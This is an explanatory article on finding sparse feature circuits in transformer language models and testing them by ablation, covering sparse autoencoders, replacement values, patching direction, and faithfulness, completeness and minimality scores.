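# Finding Sparse Feature Circuits in Neural Networks and Testing Them by Ablation

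## Features, circuits and the question they answer

A sparse feature circuit is a proposed explanation of one behaviour of a neural network, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject or continuing a numbered list. It consists of a small set of interpretable features inside the network and the connections between them. Research on these circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out a trained network's procedure from the numbers inside it.

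The main test of a proposed circuit is ablation. Researchers replace the activity of chosen parts of the network with a value that carries no information about the current input, run the rest of the network, and check whether the behaviour persists. They developed many of these methods on attention heads and neurons before applying them to features, so it matters which of these a result concerns.

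### Inside a transformer

The networks are transformers, the type behind current language models. Such a transformer takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. Pythia-70M, a small open model that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) use the words "The man I saw yesterday", which make five tokens, to explain how the model works. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of 512 numbers.

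From then on, every token has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Pythia-70M has six layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part.

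The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Only these heads move information from one token's stream to another's. For each token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The more closely an earlier token's key matches the current token's query, the more weight the earlier token gets. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by a final matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

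The MLP part works on each token separately. It is made of neurons, which Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, compare to pattern detectors. A neuron multiplies the stream by its own set of weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The resulting number, the neuron's activation, scales a fixed output vector, and the scaled vector goes into the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, one layer comes to two additions:

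x_mid = x_pre + Σₕ attnₕ(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x_pre is a token's residual stream before the layer, and h indexes the attention heads, which also use the residual streams of earlier tokens. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP also receives x_pre.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final token's stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Because every head and MLP only adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of their outputs and the original embedding. We can therefore ask how much one part contributed, but measuring this takes some work because each part also changes the input of the parts after it.

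### From neurons to features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them poor units for an explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If we learned that this neuron mattered for some behaviour, we still would not know which of these four responses was involved.

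One proposed cause is superposition, in which a vector stores more properties than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five artificial properties in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important properties when all five occurred often, but stored extra ones as overlapping directions when the properties were rare. With overlapping directions, one active property looks like slight activity in others, but this interference is small if few properties are active at once.

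Superposition cannot fully explain why a single neuron responds to several different contexts. Bricken and colleagues give a case with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the lowest achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two contexts, even though nothing is in superposition.

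If the meaningful units are directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

The vector x is the activation to be rewritten, for example the residual stream at one token after the third layer. Each vᵢ is a unit vector that represents feature i and is the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this input and is zero for most features. The vector b is a constant offset, and the error ε(x) is the part of x that the features and offset don't reproduce. Training the SAE minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Marks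 and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional vectors. In the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

This training makes no use of meaning. People label the features afterwards, based on the texts that activate them and the outputs they promote. A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a trial on artificial data with 3,200 known features, in which one common SAE design explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the features. Another design recovered nearly all of them, but the first result is still a reason to treat a "feature" found by an SAE as a candidate for a real feature.

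Without the error term, the equation is false, and a network that runs on reconstructions alone is a different network from the one under study. Adding the error back restores the model's original output exactly. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error held 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, and replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction at a single layer raised Pythia-70M's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured unexplained variance from 6 per cent at the first layer up to 53 per cent at a late one.

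Keeping the error as a separate component, called an error node, also shows how much of a behaviour the dictionary misses. If error nodes have large effects, part of the mechanism lies outside the labelled features. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. However, an error node is a whole vector with no label, so a circuit explains less when it relies on error nodes.

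An SAE identifies the features present at one point in the network. It gives no general account of how an MLP layer turns earlier features into later ones, because that step involves a great many neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output through sparse features, so it can stand in for the layer. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the input. In the paper's example,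 an experiment on one text may show that a Polish-surname feature drives some later feature, but not whether English surnames would drive it too. The dot products are the same for every input, so they provide evidence about this beyond the one text. Like an SAE, a transcoder is an approximation, and the difference between its output and the real layer's is an error.

### What a circuit claims

In a computation graph, the nodes are quantities in a calculation, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first feeds into the second. In older graphs of transformers, the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. To get a graph of features, Marks and colleagues replace the activation vector with the right-hand side of the SAE equation as the model runs, wherever they have an SAE. The vector keeps its value, so the output does not change, but the feature strengths and the error become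 separate quantities that a researcher can set by hand. Each node in this graph is one feature or one error at one token position. Edges can skip layers because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream remains available to all later ones.

A circuit is a small subgraph of this graph. Anyone who proposes a circuit is claiming that its nodes and edges account for a particular behaviour. If the claim is right, the behaviour should survive when everything outside the circuit is ablated (sufficiency) and disappear when only the circuit is ablated (necessity).

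Subject-verb agreement is the standard example. Marks and colleagues take "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input, a pair that differs only in grammatical number. A single number, the metric, stands for the behaviour:

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

Suppose that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02. Then m is about −2.3. If the two probabilities are swapped after "The teachers", m is about +2.3. The metric does not measure how likely the model is to continue with some other word, such as "smiled". It equals the difference between the two logits, because softmax divides the exponentials of both by the same total.

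A researcher can run the model on "The teacher", set one feature to the strength it had on "The teachers", and recompute everything after it. The change in m is that feature's indirect effect. In the invented figures, m differs by 4.6 between the two prompts, so a feature that alone carried the information that the subject is plural would raise m by about that much.

Solinsky and Pakhomov hypothesize a mechanism for the longer phrase "The man I saw yesterday". The embedding of "man" contains a singular-noun feature. An attention head gives "man" a high weight when it processes "yesterday", and copies the number information to that token. The head's output matrix turns this information into a feature for singular verbs, which raises the logits of "is", "does" and "says". Their experiments partly support this hypothesis. Removing plural features from plural subjects made Pythia-70M produce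 singular verbs, but the singular features had less influence. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

In "The teachers" the subject is already the last token, so the copying step is unnecessary. A circuit found on such short phrases may therefore lack parts that the model needs for longer sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that the model used for plural verbs only when other words came between the subject and verb. They also object to metrics built on one verb pair. "Is" and "are" help form the present progressive ("are teaching"), so a feature that changes m may concern tense and aspect more than number. Their own metric covers many verbs. A circuit therefore explains a behaviour as measured by a particular metric on a particular set of inputs.

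### Why a search is needed

Any subset of the components could be the circuit. Gemma-2-2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, and there are about 5.6 billion ways to choose five of them. Counting subsets of every size gives a 71-digit number. At a finer grain, the model has 239,616 MLP neurons, and the SAEs that Li and Subramani used for its residual stream supply 425,984 features. Sparsity helps somewhat, because a feature whose strength is the same on the clean and patch inputs cannot explain the difference between them. Excluding such features still left 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example.

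*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls the exact search an intractable combinatorial problem, and practical methods use approximations. Greedy procedures, which decide on one component at a time, reduce the number of tests to roughly the size of the graph, or to its square for a stronger guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that these procedures can still stop at a set containing a smaller set that would also pass.

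Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit of attention heads that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search. Their method starts with the whole network and goes through the edges one by one, deleting each one whose removal leaves performance intact. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this can discard backup components, which do little until the component they back up is gone.

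In 2024, Marks and colleagues moved the search for circuits to SAE features, using gradient-based estimates instead of a separate run for every component. They reported that small feature circuits accounted for much of Pythia-70M's agreement behaviour. By 2026, extracting a circuit took so little compute that Li and Subramani could do it separately for each of 1,000 examples in each of six tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether learned features are a better unit than neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for neurons.

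Most of the methods follow a common sequence, though few papers carry out every step. The first step, attribution, estimates the effect of every component at once, using a calculation that takes little compute and is usually based on gradients. Selection then uses the estimates to choose a small set, by applying a threshold, tracing back from the output, or adding and deleting members one at a time. Completion looks for what the first selection missed, such as backup components or the upstream components that feed into a selected feature. Finally, the ablation test runs the real network with parts of it replaced, so it does not rely on the estimates used to choose the set. The result still depends on the replacement value, because zero, an average and a value taken from another input can each give a different result.

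## What is put in place of a removed component

Later calculations in a transformer take a component's output as an input, so an ablation has to replace that output with some other value. A vector of zeros is one such replacement, but the component may never produce it in normal use.

Let a(x) be the component's value on the current input x. The table lists the common replacements and what each one leaves in place.

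| Replacement | Value written instead of a(x) | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Task mean | Average of a(x′) over inputs x′ from the task | Whatever is constant across the task |
| Task mean by position | The same average, taken separately at each token position | Also whatever is constant at that position |
| Pretraining mean | Average of a(x′) over general training text | Whatever is constant across ordinary text |
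| Resampling | a(x′) for a random x′ from the task | Task constants, plus details of the wrong input |
| Paired input | a(x_patch), from the partner of x | Everything the two inputs share |
| Optimal constant | The single value that minimises expected loss on the task | Whatever fixed value helps most |

### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Setting a component's output to zero removes the most, because it deletes both the component's response to the current input and anything it contributes on every input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows why this matters with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its algorithm is known in advance. At each position the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of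 the tokens, which are the same in every text. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit if we replace its value with zeros, which removes the positions, but not if we use its value from another text, which changes nothing.

An earlier comparison scored three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods ablated with values from other inputs. None fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to ablate connections, as the third already did, instead of whole components. When they scored the methods against the circuit for the type of ablation the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In GPT-2's name-completion task, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the parts that determine that a name should come next, while mean ablation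 suits one who wants to study only which name the model chooses.

Averaging over task data requires a suitable set of inputs. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced the name-completion circuit, averaged over sentences with three different names, so no name was repeated. When the sentences follow a template, it makes sense to average each position separately, because the subject always falls in the same place. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement. They used as a baseline the performance of the network with all its nodes set to these averages, which carry information about the task but none about the particular sentence. But an average may be a value that never occurs. If a plural feature has strength 4 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones, its average is 2, and later layers may never have received that value in training.

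*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces each removed component with its mean activation over the pretraining data. The components are neurons and individual channels in small models trained on Python code with most weights held at zero. Using the pretraining mean also removes information specific to the task as a whole, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it.

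Gao and colleagues replaced each removed component's value with an average rather than its value on a paired input (patching), partly because patching can miss parts of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model must follow a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching does not disrupt the copying of that name, and a search based on patching misses the components that copy it. In early experiments, patching made good scores easier to get, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

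A paired input can also be useful because it is narrow. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of replacing values from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Using values from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, and using values from an Italian version locates those that handle the language. Neither experiment detects components that respond alike to both of its prompts. An older method creates the second input automatically by adding random noise to the token embeddings, but its results depend heavily on the amount of noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommended replacing tokens instead. They had tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input push a model into abnormal states.

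### The constant that does the least damage

A replacement value can do harm in two ways, called deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). Suppose the input is "The teacher" and we replace one component's value with the value it takes on "The teachers". The network loses that component's evidence that the subject is singular (deletion) and gains false evidence that it is plural (spoofing). Later layers may then combine contradictory signals of a kind that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the network relied on the component.

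To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. The expectation E runs over inputs from the task. Because a* has no formula, it is found by gradient descent, starting from the task mean.

The exact optimal constant, a*, never gives a higher expected loss than zero, the mean or a random resample. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower loss than a*. A random resample is chosen independently of x, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, which also cannot be lower than the loss at a*. This proof does not cover paired inputs, because the partner depends on x and may pass on useful information about it.

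Li and Janson ablated single attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on name completion. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 33 per cent of that under mean ablation and 18 per cent of that under resampling. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing, because all four withhold the same information about the input. They also searched for circuits under each kind of ablation. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62 per cent lower loss than the best under mean ablation, and 32 per cent lower than the best under paired inputs.

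The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so a search over many candidate circuits would have to refit them for each one. The fitted constants can also add a fixed bias that helps on the task, such as one that makes names more likely in general. A circuit may then pass the test without the components that normally provide that bias.

### Zero for one feature and for all of them

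Most features are off on most inputs, which makes zero a more natural choice for a feature than for a head. In the SAEs that Li and Subramani used for Gemma-2-2B, roughly 100 of about 16,000 features per layer are active at a given token. Setting one of these to zero usually produces a combination of features similar to those that occur without ablation. For a rare feature, the average over general text is also close to zero. For example, a feature that is active at strength 5 on one token in a hundred averages 0.05. The average over task data can be far higher, because researchers choose tasks on which the relevant features are active.

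Zeroing every feature at once leaves only the constant offset b and the error ε(x). This doesn't happen on normal tokens, which always have some features active. A sufficiency test comes close to this state because it ablates everything outside a small circuit.

How researchers treat the error nodes can change the result as much as how they treat the features. Li and Subramani compute each error on the clean input and hold it fixed while they zero features. An error node late in the network therefore still carries information from the clean run, even after they ablate the early features that helped produce that information. This can make a removed circuit look less necessary than it is, and a kept circuit look more sufficient than it is.

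In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors of the MLP and attention outputs did less damage than removing those of the residual stream. They also found that ablating only a few nodes of the agreement circuit, with all the error nodes left in place, eliminated the model's performance on the task. So the errors alone could not perform the task, although the retained circuit needed some of them.

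### Two directions of patching

Researchers measure the indirect effect, as defined earlier, by running the network on the clean input with one value taken from the patch input, which is called noising. In denoising, they run the network on the patch input and insert a clean value. Noising tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

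Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose that component C is active only when A and B both are. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its patch value, and only denoising C does. Now suppose that C needs just one of A and B. Noising A alone changes nothing because B is enough, whereas denoising either one restores the behaviour. Noising can therefore miss backup components, and denoising can miss components that only work together.

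Denoising a late component can also fail to reveal the earlier components it depends on. In a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring that neuron's clean value restores the answer, because the value already includes the effects of the earlier components in the clean run. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

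Researchers can test a whole circuit by inserting clean values into it during a run on the patch input, or by inserting patch values into everything else during a clean run. Both methods measure how well the circuit reproduces the full model, but Miller and colleagues point out that the first lets the clean signal spread along connections outside the circuit. Putting patch values on every connection outside the circuit prevents this.

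### Why a raw logit can mislead

Before the unembedding matrix computes the logits, a transformer divides the final residual vector by a measure of its size. Removing components tends to shrink the vector and therefore the divisor, which scales up all the logits by the same factor. In an invented example, the right answer has a logit of 12 and the next-highest logit is 10. If the divisor stayed the same, an ablation would lower these to 10.8 and 9.9. If the divisor also falls by a fifth, both are multiplied by 1.25 and become 13.5 and about 12.4. The right answer's logit has risen, although its lead has shrunk from 2 to about 1.1.

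Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measures damage by the margin, which is the logit of the model's original answer minus that of its strongest rival. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the margin unchanged. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number can change the margin's size but not its sign, and the margin reaches zero at the point where the prediction changes. Oskin removed MLP neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's output) from a model he had trained using the GPT-2 small architecture. The changes in the raw logit and the margin typically had opposite signs in 3 per cent of cases. On models trained by others, the figure reached 45 per cent.

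Probabilities are also a flawed measure because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits most, but it can mislead too. In a denoising experiment, the network initially strongly favors the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the network weakens that preference, which raises the difference and looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately exposes such cases.

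### How far the choice changes the result

The name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues shows how much a sufficiency score can move. They reported that the circuit, made of attention heads, recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
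- Resampled values gave lower scores than means, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, lowered the score.
- Averaging over a larger set of sentences to get the replacement value raised it.

The test that best matches the original claim, which was about particular connections at particular positions, gave a median score well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The percentage can become very large when the full model barely prefers one name, which helps explain why averaging the percentages gives a different result from taking the percentage of the averages. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit papers and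 found that no two used the same ablation procedure.

The results of removal tests depend less on the choice of replacement. Li and Subramani removed the circuits of six tasks from five models and measured the accuracy lost on each task, replacing the removed components once with zeros and once with per-position averages over corrupted inputs. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the losses under the two replacements correlated at 0.97. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the attribution method. They only set SAE features to zero, so the comparison does not cover them.

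Oskin ran both kinds of test on the same sets of neurons and attention channels:

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit removed: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Only the circuit kept: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

In the removal test, the rest of the network keeps its ordinary values, and a large contribution is lost whatever replaces it. When only the circuit is kept, replacement values fill almost the whole network. Oskin attributes the high score for zeros to the large amount of activity that lowers the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this activity too, so the answer's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. Gao and colleagues had defended means by arguing that abnormal states should hurt a circuit's performance far more often than they help. Oskin's low score under means is compatible with that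 argument, but his result for zeros shows that it can't safely be extended to them.

The results of removal tests can also depend on what replaces the component. In Li and Janson's tests, the losses for single components differed several-fold between replacements, and the ranking of components changed too. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking from paired inputs, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant. Findings about whether removing a whole circuit breaks a behaviour seem more robust than estimates of how much any one component matters.

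Sufficiency tests need one more control, because the background may produce the answer without any circuit. Oskin zeroed every neuron and attention channel at the position being predicted, leaving only the token's embedding there, while the other positions ran normally. The model still gave its original answer for 12 per cent of 150 predictions. He calls this share the floor and excludes those predictions, because their answers can't be attributed to any kept set.

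The floor depends on what replaces the removed components. Besides zeros, Oskin tried the output of a fixed linear map from each layer's input, which approximates the routine part of what the layer adds. This background alone gave the right token for a quarter of predictions. For the rest, a search for small sufficient sets found a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when using zeros. Small sufficient sets therefore exist under both backgrounds, but the search ran separately for each, so the result does not show that any one set is sufficient under both. The linear map is also a milder ablation than zeros because it uses the network's current state and so passes on some information about the input.

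## How sufficiency, necessity and minimality are measured

Once researchers have settled on a replacement value, they can test a circuit with four measurements of the metric, each averaged over a set of inputs. Call the full network M, the circuit C and the empty circuit ∅. Then m(M) is the metric in the intact network, and m(∅) is the metric after researchers ablate every component. For m(C) they ablate everything outside the circuit, and for m(M∖C) they ablate the circuit and leave the rest running. Two scores put the results on a common scale:

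faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

complement score = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If m(M) = 4.0, m(∅) = 0.5, m(C) = 3.3 and m(M∖C) = 1.2, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 and the complement score is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. The circuit alone recovers 80 per cent of the performance lost under full ablation, and the rest of the network recovers 20 per cent. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a complement score of 0. Marks and colleagues used both scores for SAE features, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses them for neurons. Both papers call the complement score "completeness", a term used in a stricter sense below.

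The two scores in this example add up to 1, as they always do when each component adds a fixed amount to the metric regardless of the others. But components often interact. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit contains one of them, both scores are 1. If the circuit contains half of a mechanism that needs both halves, both scores are 0. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) distinguishes how much performance a circuit can support, which faithfulness measures, from how much the intact model depends on the circuit. The paper adds a necessity score called "kill", which amounts to 1 minus the complement score, or 0.8 in the example.

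Some researchers leave out m(∅) and divide by m(M). In the example this would give 0.825 and 0.3, and an empty circuit would score 0.125. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) do this in *Sparse Transformer* with the probability of a single next token. Leaving out m(∅) matters little there if the fully ablated network gives that token almost no probability. They trained a small model in which only eight MLP neurons per layer fire at a time. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95, and its complement scored 0.2. For 14 of 15 further prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95.

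Researchers have not agreed on how high a circuit's faithfulness score must be. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searches over connections and takes the smallest circuit it finds with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. The score also depends on which part of the network the test covers. Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on new sentences and scored them only from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers tend to respond to specific words, which may not appear in the new sentences.

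Averages can also hide disagreements between the circuit and the model. If the full model scores 4 on each of two inputs and the circuit scores 6 and 2, the averages match and faithfulness is 1. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which builds formal statistical tests for circuits, compares the circuit with the model on each input before averaging. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks whether the circuit chooses the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a circuit that is always right agrees with it on 90 per cent of prompts but reproduces none of its mistakes.

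### Scores above one and below zero

Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose some components outside the circuit in the example suppress the answer, and ablating them raises m(C) from 3.3 to 4.5. Faithfulness is then 4.0 / 3.5, or about 1.14.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small with 26 attention heads, two of which work against the correct name. Removing those two from the circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the full model, even though both heads take part in the model's behaviour. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 attention heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's margin, while a set of 189 did better alone than the intact model.

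Faithfulness is negative when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness of −0.85 for a GPT-2 name-completion circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's connections, measured on the same type of sentence used to find the circuit.

Whether a score of 1.2 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that some researchers want the components that improve performance, while others want every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. They define a score for each purpose, using the faithfulness f of circuits of many sizes:

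CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit a method selects when it may keep a share k of the network. A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, and the best CMD (circuit-model distance) is 0. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at nearly every size, its CPR is about 1.2 and its CMD is about 0.2. If their faithfulness is 0.8 instead, the CPR falls to about 0.8 but the CMD is still about 0.2.

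*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise methods for finding harmful components. A method that ranks components by the absolute size of their effect includes strong suppressors in its small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. The objection seems fair for small circuits, since a suppressor may be added before many of the components it normally counteracts.

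### Completeness

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Their version of faithfulness is the plain difference |m(M) − m(C)|, which was 0.46 for the name-completion circuit. The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the full network to respond alike when they lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

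should be small. If K is empty, this is the faithfulness difference. If K is the whole circuit, it becomes |m(∅) − m(M∖C)|, which is the complement score before division. Both equal 0.7 in the worked example.

A circuit can pass at these two extremes and still fail when only some of its features are removed. Suppose a network produces the answer when feature B is active together with either A or D, and the circuit consists of A and B. The circuit produces the answer alone, so its faithfulness is 1. Without the circuit, only D remains, which is not enough, so the complement score is 0. Neither score shows that D is missing from the circuit. We can detect this by removing A from both the circuit and the full network, since the network still produces the answer through B and D but the circuit does not.

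Checking every K is infeasible for all but tiny circuits. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, each requiring two measurements over a whole dataset, and a circuit of 100 features has about 10³⁰. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K:

- They drew subsets at random.
- They removed an entire class of heads with the same role, such as those that copy the correct name to the output.
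- They built K greedily. Starting with an empty set, they repeatedly drew ten random heads from the circuit and added the one that did most to increase the incompleteness score.

The random subsets and the classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads with different roles, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing. A greedy search can prove that a circuit is incomplete but not that it is complete, because the search may miss a high-scoring set.

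Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the two suppressing heads or the backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the same removals broke the circuit but not the model. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits did about equally badly.

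Many later papers test only the removal of the whole circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, citing the concern that a small sample of subsets can be unreliable. The single test is easier to repeat, but it covers only one choice of K and would miss feature D in the example above.

### Minimality

The third criterion is meant to exclude irrelevant members. For each member v, there must be some subset K of the other members for which

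|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)|

is large. In other words, v has to matter after some other removal, even if it makes no difference while the circuit is whole. This allows backup components to count.

This requirement is lenient because each member needs only one suitable K. Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for each of the 26 heads, but the effect of removing a head varied greatly. With three related heads already removed, removing one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For one backup head, the largest drop they report is from 0.45 to 0.41, a change equal to about 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

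Other researchers use "minimal" for a circuit that is as small as possible. The two meanings conflict when there are backups, since a circuit with two copies of a mechanism meets Wang and colleagues' criterion although either copy would be enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four levels of the size-based meaning, using a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute

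v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six values with ⊕. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. A circuit passes the test if it gives the same output as the network for every input.

- At the weakest level, at least one member must be indispensable. The full network qualifies because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing.
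- An irreducible circuit fails after the loss of any one member. The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} is irreducible, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which passes.
- At the next level, no removal of any group of members leaves a passing circuit. The set {v₂, v₄} qualifies, since neither component gives x₂ alone.
- A smallest circuit has the fewest members of all that pass. Here it is {v₁}.

A language model can likewise have an irreducible circuit that contains a smaller one, if one feature promotes an answer and another suppresses it by a similar amount. Removing either feature changes the metric, but removing both may leave it roughly unchanged.

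### Testing one component

Researchers can ask of a single component v whether the network needs it, whether it is enough alone, and whether the proposed circuit needs it. Each question has its own measurement:

- Removing v from the intact network lowers the metric by m(M) − m(M∖{v}).
- Restoring v alone to a fully ablated network raises the metric by m({v}) − m(∅).
- Removing v from the circuit lowers the metric by m(C) − m(C∖{v}).

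The answers can differ because components interact. In this example, only two features, A and B, affect the metric, which runs from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the results of removing A from the intact network and of restoring A alone.

| Relation | Both active | Only A | Only B | Neither | Drop without A | Gain from A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
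| Addition | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

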